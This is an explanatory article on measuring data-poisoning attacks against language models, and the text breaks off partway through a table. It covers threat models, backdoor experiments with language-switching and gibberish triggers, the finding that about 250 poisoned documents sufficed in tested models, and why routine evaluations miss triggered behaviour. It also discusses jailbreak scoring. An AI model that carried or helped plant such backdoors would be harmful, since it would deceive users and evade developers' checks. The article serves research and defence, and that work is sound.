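# Measuring the success of data poisoning: attack success, side effects, detection, attribution, persistence and influence

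## What data poisoning is and how experiments test it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of an AI model's training data. An attacker adds or alters examples so that a model trained on them misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The attacker does not need to break into the developer's computers or alter the finished model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

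*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with data, while others include tampering with the training procedure and giving the victim a finished, corrupted model. The review calls the wider practice "model poisoning" and reserves "data poisoning" for attacks that change only the training data. The difference matters for judging how realistic an attack is, because someone who controls the training procedure has far more power than someone who can only get text into a dataset.

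### How a model learns, and who can reach the data

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed it an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that came next more probable. Nobody marks which passages are true or well meant, and a passage only has to be in the training text to affect the model.

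A pretrained model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people compare alternative answers, and their choices become a signal of quality. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training uses much less data than pretraining, and developers choose that data more carefully.

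Outsiders can affect both stages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the training text for its model Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 10 trillion tokens. The text includes Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), datasets from the sharing platforms GitHub and Hugging Face, pages collected by the company's own crawler, private datasets from third parties, and the chats of users who allow that use. For Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that the company uses crowd workers for tasks that include "preference selection". Training may therefore draw on the words or judgements of anyone with a public website, anyone who uploads a dataset, some users and some hired annotators.

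That list of possible entry points doesn't show that poisoned data gets through them. Anthropic also describes removing duplicates and filtering the data with classifiers, so a page that the crawler collects may never reach the model. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats every training stage as a possible entry point but acknowledges that such attacks "remain largely theoretical in deployed LLMs". Most of what is known about poisoned language models comes from experiments in which researchers poisoned their own models.

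### Untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and backdoors

Attackers can have different aims in poisoning a model. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse at everything, or at least bad enough that people stop using it. For example, in a 2008 study, researchers put words typical of legitimate email into the spam used to train a filter, and the filter began to throw away real mail. NIST points out that these attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures because the damage is general.

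A targeted attack changes the model's output on a small number of chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged. An image classifier might misidentify one person, or a chatbot might give a false answer about one company. Overall accuracy barely changes, so a developer who looks only at averages is unlikely to notice the attack.

A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is in the input. In the first experiment of this kind, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the researchers' choosing. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. In text, the trigger can be a single token, a whole sentence or a style of writing, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences.

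A backdoor works only if its trigger appears in the input after training. If the trigger is a string that nobody types by accident, the attacker or an accomplice has to supply it. If it is an ordinary phrase, such as a product name, normal users will set it off without knowing, and the backdoor becomes hard to distinguish from a targeted attack on questions about that product. The terminology is inconsistent here. NIST classifies one attack on language models as targeted poisoning even though it depends on "a particular trigger word or phrase". In practice, who will encounter the behaviour and how often matters more than the label.

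### The standard experiment

An experiment begins with a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. White-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers know almost nothing about its internals, and gray-box attackers fall in between. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), one of the main studies of poisoning in language models, assumes an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples in any way. This attacker wants a backdoor that works when the trigger is present and leaves the model's behaviour and abilities intact when it is absent.

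A threat model is an assumption about the attacker's powers. An experiment shows what would happen if someone had those powers, but doesn't test whether anyone does. Some threat models assume a lot in the attacker's favor. Fendley and colleagues note that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets the researchers check in advance that the poison works.

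After defining the threat model, the researchers make two versions of the training data, one clean and one with poisoned examples mixed in. Ideally, they then train one model on each version, keep everything else the same, and test both models.

Language switching makes a good example because it is harmless and easy to score. The poisoned examples are English passages in which a certain phrase appears and the text then carries on in another language. A model that has learned the backdoor writes English as usual until it meets the phrase, and then changes to, say, German. The tests use passages that were not in the training data, in three versions:

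| Test input | Clean model | Poisoned model, if the backdoor works as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English text | Continues in English | Continues in English |
| English text with a phrase that resembles the trigger | Continues in English | Continues in English |
| English text with the trigger | Continues in English | Switches to German |

The bottom row gives the attack success rate, the share of relevant test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. The top row shows whether the model still behaves normally for everyone else. Without it, a broken model that always wrote German would get a perfect score. The middle row tests whether the model switches language only when it sees the exact trigger. A model that switches at any odd-looking phrase hasn't learned the specific trigger, and ordinary users would soon notice. The clean model is included for comparison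 because models can behave strangely even when no one has poisoned them.

Souly and colleagues ran the three tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published snapshots from throughout its training. They resumed pretraining from the halfway snapshot with poisoned examples mixed into the data. Immediately after poisoning, the model switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared, and its scores on ordinary and near-trigger text did not get worse. They also poisoned fine-tuning data, using a different backdoor, so the design works at either stage of training.

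Those results help explain why routine testing can miss a backdoor. A developer's standard evaluations consist of ordinary inputs, the top row of the table, where a successful attack looks the same as no attack. The difference is visible only to someone who tries the trigger or another input that activates the backdoor.

Training a large model twice is expensive, so researchers often don't train a second model without the poison for comparison. In their largest experiment, with 72 models trained from scratch, Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. They judged success by comparing each model's text with the trigger to the same model's text without it. This is a sensible substitute for showing that the trigger makes a difference, but it can't show whether the poison changed the model's behaviour when the trigger is absent.

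The French research institute Inria ran a larger experiment and released the resulting models. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French and English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a modern model. During pretraining, the researchers planted two harmless backdoors, each triggered by a sequence of three Latin words. One was meant to switch the output from English to French, the other from English to German. The models saw 25,600 poisoned examples for each backdoor, each example once. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 documents from a newer web collection than the one in the training data. The smallest model switched to French in 91.2% of cases and to German in 89.6%, and the largest in 99.3% and 99.0%.

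The published percentages cover only text with the triggers, so they don't show how often the models switch language on near-trigger text. There is also no clean version for comparison, because every Gaperon model contains the poison. However, the two triggers act as a rough control for each other. Even if a bilingual model sometimes switched to French just because a text contained Latin, that wouldn't explain why a different set of Latin words makes the same model switch to German nearly every time. It's hard to see what besides the poisoning could produce this pattern.

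Releasing models like these follows the recommendation in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that developers plant benign, controlled backdoors in large training runs so that others can study them. The language switch is also convenient because researchers can score it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes an assistant obey harmful requests usually can't be measured until the model has had some post-training.

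Language switching is convenient to test, but it uses an ability the model already has, such as writing in French. Teaching a model a false belief or a habit of writing insecure code may be different. Two papers study how language-switch triggers work inside the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which examined the Gaperon models, says that backdoors for shifting sentiment or producing harmful content may operate through other mechanisms. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) extends the caution to single-token triggers and to backdoors planted during fine-tuning. A 99% success rate for switching to French is good evidence that pretraining poison can work at scale, but weaker evidence about any particular harm.

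### Poison in the model, or in what the model reads

Many deployed assistants search the web or a store of documents when they receive a question, then give the model the results along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it allows content to be planted without access to training data. Retrieval contamination is false or planted content that a system reads when it answers, without any change to the trained model. NIST distinguishes data poisoning from attacks through retrieval by what the attacker controls: some of the training data in the first case, and resources that the system will read at the time of use, such as web pages, in the second.

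Suppose someone publishes a page with an invented story about a product recall, and some months later a chatbot repeats the story. The page may have entered the training data, so that the claim is now in the model's parameters. It is also possible that the claim is not in the parameters and the system retrieved the page just before answering. The wording of the answer could be identical in both cases.

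A developer can find out by switching retrieval off and asking again, or by checking the logs. An outsider often can do neither. Citations help less than one might hope. A link to the false page shows that the system found it, but the model may have held the same claim already; a missing link proves little, since a system may read pages that it doesn't cite. Dates are sometimes more useful. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1, so if that model repeats a story first published in September, retrieval is by far the likelier route. For older stories, both routes stay open. (So does a third: models also make things up, and a false answer need not have an attacker behind it.)

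Removing or blocking the page can end retrieval contamination, but a claim in the model's weights stays there until someone changes the model. If a chatbot repeats planted web content, that doesn't show that its training data was poisoned, and a high success rate in a training experiment is not evidence about search results. Hershkovitz observes that retrieval contamination can also end up in the weights when developers later train on material that a system retrieved.

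### Success in the laboratory and success in the world

If the poisoned model in the language-switch experiment responded in German whenever the trigger appeared and at no other time, and on every other test matched an otherwise identical model trained on clean data, the researchers would correctly report a success rate of 100%. But they put the poison into the dataset themselves, chose when training stopped, and typed in the trigger. A real attacker can't count on being able to do any of these things.

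Some research already looks beyond the success rate. Fendley and colleagues list five further measures: performance on clean inputs, the amount of poison needed, persistence, whether the poisoned examples carry correct labels, and how well the data and the model escape detection. These all describe the data or the model, not how many people encounter the poisoned behaviour or what those people then do. Hershkovitz argues that even an attack with a 95% success rate can fail operationally for reasons like these.

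Calling a poisoning attack successful in the real world requires measuring more than its success rate. At a minimum, we also need to know how much poisoned data it took, whether an outsider could have placed that data, what else changed in the model, and whether a realistic check would have caught the attack or traced it to its author. We also need to know whether the effect survives the next round of changes after training, whether it reaches users, and whether it changes anyone's decisions.

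## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is an average of scores, one for each test case. In slightly simplified notation, the general formula from Fendley and colleagues is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(y_i,\, M(x_i)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test cases, $x_i$ is a test input (including the trigger, if the attack uses one), $y_i$ is the correct answer and $M(x_i)$ is the poisoned model's output. The success function $F$ scores each output from 0 for failure to 1 for success.

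The success function $F$ depends on the attack. For an untargeted attack, $F$ is 1 whenever the output differs from the correct answer, while for a targeted attack it is 1 only when the output is the answer the attacker chose. Suppose a poisoned classifier sorts 100 news articles, none of them about sport. It labels 60 correctly, 30 as sport and 10 as other wrong topics. The success rate is 40% if the attack was untargeted and 30% if the attacker's chosen answer was "sport".

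Free text often has no single correct answer, so researchers may instead score a quality of the text, such as toxicity or sentiment. An average score of 0.3 over ten answers could mean three vicious insults and seven polite replies, or ten replies that are all a little rude. Fendley and colleagues describe values between 0 and 1 as uncertainty about success in one place and as the strength of the behaviour in another. These are different quantities, so readers need to know which one a paper has averaged.

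Some researchers avoid the problem by setting a threshold and counting every score above it as a success. The result can then depend on the threshold. If a clean model's answers all score 0.45 for bias and a poisoned model's all score 0.55, a threshold of 0.5 gives success rates of 0% and 100%, while a threshold of 0.6 gives 0% for both. The poison raised the scores by 0.1 in both cases. Reporting the distribution of scores for both models would show this increase.

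### Which cases count and how to score them

The rate also depends on the choice of test cases. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label every film review with a certain trigger positive, and half the test reviews are already positive. Any competent model will label those correctly, with or without a backdoor. If the backdoor makes the classifier label 60% of the negative reviews positive, the success rate is 60% among negative reviews and 80% among all reviews. *BITE* (2022) and *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), two papers on backdoors in text classifiers, therefore leave out cases that already belong to the attacker's chosen class.

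Researchers testing chatbots have to decide whether to count refusals and broken answers. If a model repeats a planted claim in 40 of 100 answers and refuses in another 20, the attack success rate is 40% if the refusals are counted in the total and 50% if they are excluded. Either figure can be useful, as long as the researchers state which one they are reporting.

Someone or something must then decide whether each output is a success. A simple program can check whether a text has switched to German, but "harmful" or "slanted" usually takes human raters or another language model, and both make mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, worked out what those mistakes do to success rates for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes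 that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

$$t\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for instance, the judge has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ on one system but $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ on the other. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy doesn't rule this out.

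False alarms matter most when an attack rarely works. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a true success rate of 1% is measured as almost 6%, and most of the apparent successes are errors by the judge.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak tested on two older Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its success rates were 24% against Haiku and 40% against Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. They also describe a judge that flagged answers containing only a marker for an unknown word or the end of the text. A poisoning experiment could easily encounter the same error, because a badly damaged model may produce a lot of empty or garbled output.

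### Subtracting the clean model's rate

To find out how much the poison contributed to a success rate, researchers can run the same triggered test cases through a clean model and subtract its rate from the poisoned model's. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) calls the result the attack success rate difference.

They had good reason to want it. Some backdoors in text classifiers use a style of writing or a sentence structure as the trigger, and papers had reported very high success rates for them. Shen and colleagues trained clean and poisoned versions of the same classifiers and tested both on the same rewritten sentences. These are some of their results for BERT, a language model that was then a common basis for classifiers:

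| Test set and trigger | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech data, rewritten as poetry | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 |
| Film reviews, rewritten as poetry | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |
| Film reviews, changed sentence structure | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Film reviews, simple inserted trigger | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |

All four poisoned models have success rates of at least 90%, but the backdoor explains almost none of the success rate in the first row. Shen and colleagues found two causes for the high clean rates. Rewriting made some sentences so unusual that an ordinary classifier got them wrong. The researchers' check flagged 21.1% of the film reviews in poetic style as unlike the training data. Rewriting also changed the meaning of some sentences, so the attacker's label was now correct.

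The difference can also mislead, because a high clean rate leaves little room for an increase. In the first row, no attack could have scored more than 11.45 points. In the second, the clean model had no success in 20.55% of cases, so a gain of 13.90 points means that the poison turned about two thirds of those cases into successes (assuming that it didn't undo any of the clean model's "successes"). A small difference may therefore mean a weak attack or a poor test, so it's better to report both rates than only the difference.

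Subtraction also helps with a faulty judge. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, its false alarms cancel, and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $t - f$. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, a true difference of 50 points is measured as 30. The estimate is too low, but it is still zero when the poison has no effect.

Subtracting the clean rate matters a great deal for behaviors that clean models also produce, such as false claims, insecure code or slanted opinions. It makes little difference for a backdoor as odd as switching to German in the middle of an English text, because the clean rate should be close to zero.

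### How many models to train

For a success rate $p$ measured on $N$ test prompts, the usual formula for the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which gives about 1.6 percentage points for a rate of 50% on 1,000 prompts. This covers only the uncertainty about one trained model. Training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, which researchers fix with a number called a seed. A different seed produces a different model, on which the attack may succeed more or less often.

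The variation between training runs can be much larger than the error from the test prompts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, repeated one experiment with three seeds and got success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. The average, 51.9%, is a poor predictor of a fourth run's result. With only one run, they could have reported a weak attack or a strong one, and the error bar from the test prompts would have been narrow either way.

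*Large Language Models are Good Attackers* averages its results over five runs, which is practical for small classifiers. Few researchers can pretrain a large language model five times. A single run can still show that an attack is possible, but a small difference between single runs, such as success rates of 60% for one design and 50% for another, may be due to chance.

### One attempt or many

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can trigger the poisoned behaviour on one attempt and not on the next. Researchers can report the share of all attempts that succeed, or the share of prompts for which at least one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

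$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With a 5% chance per attempt, 32 attempts give $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or about 81%. Both figures describe the same model.

The per-attempt rate is the right one for estimating what a typical user will see, or how many bad answers to expect among a million. The at-least-once rate suits an attacker who needs only one success and loses nothing by failing, for example because the trigger will appear many times in the poisoned system's input. It is much less suitable if failures are visible, because strange behaviour in early attempts may lead someone to stop the attack before it succeeds.

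Real attempts are rarely independent with equal chances. Prompts differ, and a prompt that failed once is more likely than average to fail again. The average of 5% per attempt could come about in several ways:

| Chance of success on each attempt | Average per attempt | At least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every prompt | 5% | 81% |
| 10% for half the prompts, zero for the rest | 5% | 48% |
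| 100% for one prompt in twenty, zero for the rest | 5% | 5% |

The simple formula gives the highest of the three figures, and variation between prompts can only lower it. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the average success rate was 10.9% per attempt and 51.9% for at least one success in 32 attempts, where equal and independent chances would have produced more than 97%. Outside the laboratory, attempts are further linked because users copy each other's prompts, some systems give the same answer every time, and a developer who notices the problem can stop all later attempts at once. The formula alone can't reliably convert one rate into the other, so a study needs to measure both.

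Comparing success rates can mislead when attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for another method. The study made 392 attempts at each prompt with its own method and only one with the other. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed about 98% of the time.

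In their own experiment, they gave an old model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study, unaltered and 50 times each, with the randomness setting high. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. In the original study, the rate was 31% with one attempt and no jailbreak, and 88% with the best jailbreak and about 50 attempts. The judges were different, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. The jailbreak looks very powerful compared with the 31%, but it may add little to what the same number of plain attempts would achieve.

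Poisoning studies must give the clean model as many attempts as the poisoned one. Judge errors also accumulate with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, about 28% of prompts will have at least one "success" in 32 attempts, even if the model never misbehaves.

### Easy and hard targets

Some targeted attacks use no trigger and aim at a single input, such as one particular photograph. Researchers usually test these attacks on randomly chosen targets and report the average success rate. Because some targets are far easier than others, an attacker's chance of success on one particular photograph may be well above or below that average.

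Recent experiments on image classifiers measured how large the differences are. The researchers first trained models on clean data and recorded how often, throughout training, they classified each test image correctly. They expected images that the models got right early and consistently to be hard to poison. To test this, they took the 50 images that scored highest on this measure and the 50 that scored lowest in each of ten classes, and attacked each image with all nine possible wrong labels and eight random starting points, for a total of 72,000 attacks.

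On pictures of aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time for images the measure marked as hard and 93.83% for those it marked as easy. On three individual pictures of cars, the success rates were 22%, 90% and 99%, in the order the measure predicted. The gap between hard and easy images depended on how much of the training data was poisoned. With 1% poisoned, the attack on pictures of dogs succeeded 96% of the time for hard images and 99% for easy ones. With 0.1%, the rates were 26% and 66%.

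The attacker's choice of wrong label also affected the success rate. Attacks on pictures of birds succeeded 60% of the time with the least favourable label and 84% with the most favourable. Two estimates predicted this effect correctly more often than not. One was how far a clean model's parameters would have to move before it gave the image the attacker's chosen label, and the other was a lower bound on the amount of poison needed. Both estimates come from clean models, without running an attack.

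These measures are better at identifying the easiest and hardest images to attack than at predicting what will happen to an ordinary one. Among 200 randomly chosen pictures, the correlation between the clean-training score and attack success was only −0.14 for one attack and −0.51 for another. The prediction failed on a harder dataset with 200 classes, where in one test the attack succeeded on 66% of attempts against the supposedly hard images and 25% against the supposedly easy ones. The researchers blame the small number of training images per class, which made the clean models behave erratically.

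They recommend judging an attack by its success on the hardest targets, which makes sense for assessing whether an attacker could hit any target at will. A defender has more reason to worry about the easiest targets, particularly if the attacker doesn't mind which one to hit. The average measures neither of these, but it is the right figure when the attacker's target is effectively a random draw. It would help to publish how success varies across targets, which for language models means success rates for individual prompts or topics.

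### How the test conditions change the result

Even with the same success function and randomly chosen targets, an attack can do well in one laboratory's tests and badly in another's. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) showed this by re-creating the tests of four attacks on image classifiers and then changing one part of the set-up at a time. Two of the attacks were backdoors, and the other two, feature collision and convex polytope, targeted single images. Most of the paper's figures are averages of 100 trials.

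| Attack | Re-created original test | Common training method, with varied images | Widely used network (ResNet-18) | Network the attacker had not planned for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% | 16% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 2% |

The changes were ordinary. For the second column, the researchers used a standard training algorithm and randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as most developers already did. (The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for convex polytope, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Two of the figures match the baseline because the original test of convex polytope already used ResNet-18, and the original test of the clean-label backdoor already used a network other than the one the attacker had prepared for.

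Dataset size also changed success rates, but the direction depended on the attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share of poisoned images at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of convex polytope fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor rose from 6% to 92%, which reversed their ranking.

An attack on a single image could also depend on that exact image. When the researchers flipped the target horizontally, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time and convex polytope 40%. An attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a real car can't know exactly what picture the camera will take.

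Some of the paper's criticisms have weaker support than others. One is that earlier papers tested only one or two pairs of image classes, although success rates "change dramatically" with the classes. But the paper's own figures show a drop from 92% to 80% for feature collision and from 88% to 83% for convex polytope, and the second drop is about what chance would produce with 100 trials. The earlier experiments were even noisier, with 30, 50 and 10 trials for three different attacks.

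Schwarzschild and colleagues tested six attacks under common conditions, and no single ranking held across the tests. The best attack on a model partly pretrained on clean data succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the network and 8.5% of the time when the attacker didn't. When they trained models from scratch on the same kind of images, that attack succeeded about 2% of the time, and a different attack did best, at 26%.

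These old results for small image classifiers don't show that poisoning is weak in general. Language models have since learned backdoors with success rates above 90% under realistic training. In both cases, a success rate describes a particular combination of attack, model and training procedure.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical analogy. If 65% of patients survive two years on a new drug and 40% survive three years on the old one, we can't conclude that the new drug is better, however many patients took part. Comparing an attack given one attempt with an attack given 392 is the same kind of mistake.

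Validity also depends on the test cases. The 160 "harmful" prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues reused included requests for tips on adult dating apps. They examined ten prompts about political activities and found that only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. Seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable, but the study counted answers to those two as successful attacks. The same problem arose in poisoning experiments by Shen and colleagues, where some of the rewritten sentences had changed in meaning.

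Attack success rates for different models may not be fully comparable even when the prompts and judge are identical, since the judge may make different errors on different models. Comparing rates across kinds of harm is even harder. If one chatbot backdoor switches languages 99% of the time and another inserts a false claim 60% of the time, we can't conclude that the first attack is stronger, because there is no common scale of difficulty for the two tasks.

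Chouldechova and colleagues analyse jailbreaks, and they note that attacks through a model's weights or fine-tuning need a different formal set-up. For poisoning attack success rates to be comparable, at least the training procedure, the amount of poison and the seed must also match. Few rates from separate papers will meet these conditions. Fendley and colleagues also found few standard measures across tasks.

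Comparisons within one study are more reliable, because researchers can hold the model, the backdoor and the scoring fixed while changing one thing. For example, when Souly and colleagues raised the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, any fault in their scoring probably affected results similarly across that range. Their finding that success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples is therefore more informative than any single success rate in the paper.

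## How much poisoned data an attack needs and whether it could be placed

The efficiency of a poisoning attack is how its success depends on the amount of poison in the training data. This amount can be expressed as the number of poisoned examples, $k$ (the poison count), or as their share of all $N$ training examples, $k/N$ (the poison rate). Researchers can measure efficiency by finding the smallest $k$ that reaches a fixed level of success, such as an attack success rate of 80%.

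For large models, the most important factor is how $k$ changes as $N$ grows. If success depends on the rate, the attacker must place twenty times as much poison when the developer trains on twenty times as much clean data. But if success depends on the count, the extra clean data gives no protection and may even help the attacker, because a larger dataset draws on more sources that someone could tamper with.

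Earlier work on pretraining mostly assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, used 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. An attack on that scale sounds impractical for most people, and it would get harder as larger models are trained on more data.

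### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues tested this assumption with the 72 models described earlier, which learned to produce gibberish after a trigger. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of them on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They trained the other 36, all from the two smaller sizes, on half or double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination of model size, training set size and number of poisoned documents with three random seeds.

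They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50 on average over 300 test prompts, because the text was then noticeably garbled. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest training set, that is

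$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

The same documents make up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train a 600-million-parameter model. The poison rate differs by a factor of more than 20 between the two models, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

In pretraining, the larger models also had more data, so two effects could be cancelling out. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which might make up for the dilution. The fine-tuning experiments separate the two, because there the model stayed the same and only the data grew. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, success passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In the formula they fitted to these results, the required count grows with $\log \log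 N$, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only a handful of poisoned ones. (They caution that other formulas would fit about as well.)

The count stays nearly constant as the amount of data changes, but other training choices can change it a lot. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of data moves the parameters. In the same language-switching task with 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. The minimum for the gibberish attack may also be lower than 250, since they tested nothing between 100 and 250.

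There are bigger reasons to be cautious about applying the figure to today's leading models. Gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the result doesn't show that 250 documents could install a complex policy for stealing data in a frontier model. There is some evidence that they often couldn't. Hu and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor in models that act as agents, and had no success with 250 documents in single runs at 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, measured after post-training. Souly and colleagues didn't put their 72 models through post-training, and in their other experiments further training on clean data weakened the backdoor.

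The extrapolation in training data is also large. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens, at least 38 times the largest training set in the experiment. That jump is almost as large as the whole range that Souly and colleagues tested. The trend may well continue, but nobody has published an experiment that tests it at this scale.

Summaries can easily omit these limits. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a review of security threats by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), says in a table that "250 samples suffice" for data poisoning. That is true of one behaviour, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, at the end of pretraining.

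### When the rate still matters

A backdoor is only one kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied another: how much worse a model gets at predicting ordinary text as the poison rate $\varepsilon$ rises. They pretrained poisoned language models and matching clean ones, and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law,

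$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

with an exponent $a$ that was usually not a whole number and that changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

That is odd, because a simple argument gives $a = 2$. A well-trained model is at a minimum of its error, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the error. If a little poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, the error should rise in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the training objective is smooth enough, so a fractional exponent means that something in the training isn't smooth.

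Their proposed cause is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry a lot of the information. They built a simplified regression model with such data, where a number $q$ describes the tail (a smaller $q$ means more extreme examples) and the training method limits the influence of any one example. The exponent then depends on how much data there is for each parameter:

| Situation | Exponent $a$ | Value at $q = 2$ | Effect of cutting the poison rate to a hundredth |
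|---|---|---|---|
| Limited data per parameter | $q/(q+2)$ | 0.5 | Damage falls to a tenth |
| Ample data per parameter | $2 - 2/q$ | 1 | Damage falls to a hundredth |
| Smooth objective, no heavy tail | 2 | 2 | Damage falls to a ten-thousandth |

When data is limited, a single poisoned example can affect a parameter that has few clean examples to outweigh it. Most parameters are unaffected, but the rest are badly wrong. When data is ample, every parameter is affected by a little poisoned data, but a lot of clean data dilutes the effect.

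These results are consistent with Souly and colleagues, because a backdoor can work perfectly without measurably reducing the model's general quality. But the finding that dilution doesn't help is about backdoors and can't be generalized to all poisoning. The formulas are exact only for the simplified regression. Halder and colleagues present the link to language models as a hypothesis, and their experiments used higher poison rates than backdoor studies usually do.

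### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clean data made little difference to the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which the backdoor hardly appeared without clean data.

The main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers told a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 examples it produced contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these examples alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these lists in the fine-tuning data, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions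 from "Michael" in German and none of the questions from anyone else.

More training doesn't explain the change. When Clarke and colleagues trained on only the 5,000 poisoned examples for the same number of steps, the rate of German answers stayed at zero. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples, again without clean data, produced at most 4% German answers. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate was zero when none of the data was poisoned, 58.7% when 30% was poisoned, and zero again when all of it was poisoned.

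The same pattern appeared in three experiments that didn't involve subliminal learning:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour with the trigger | Poison without the added clean data | Best reported mixture |
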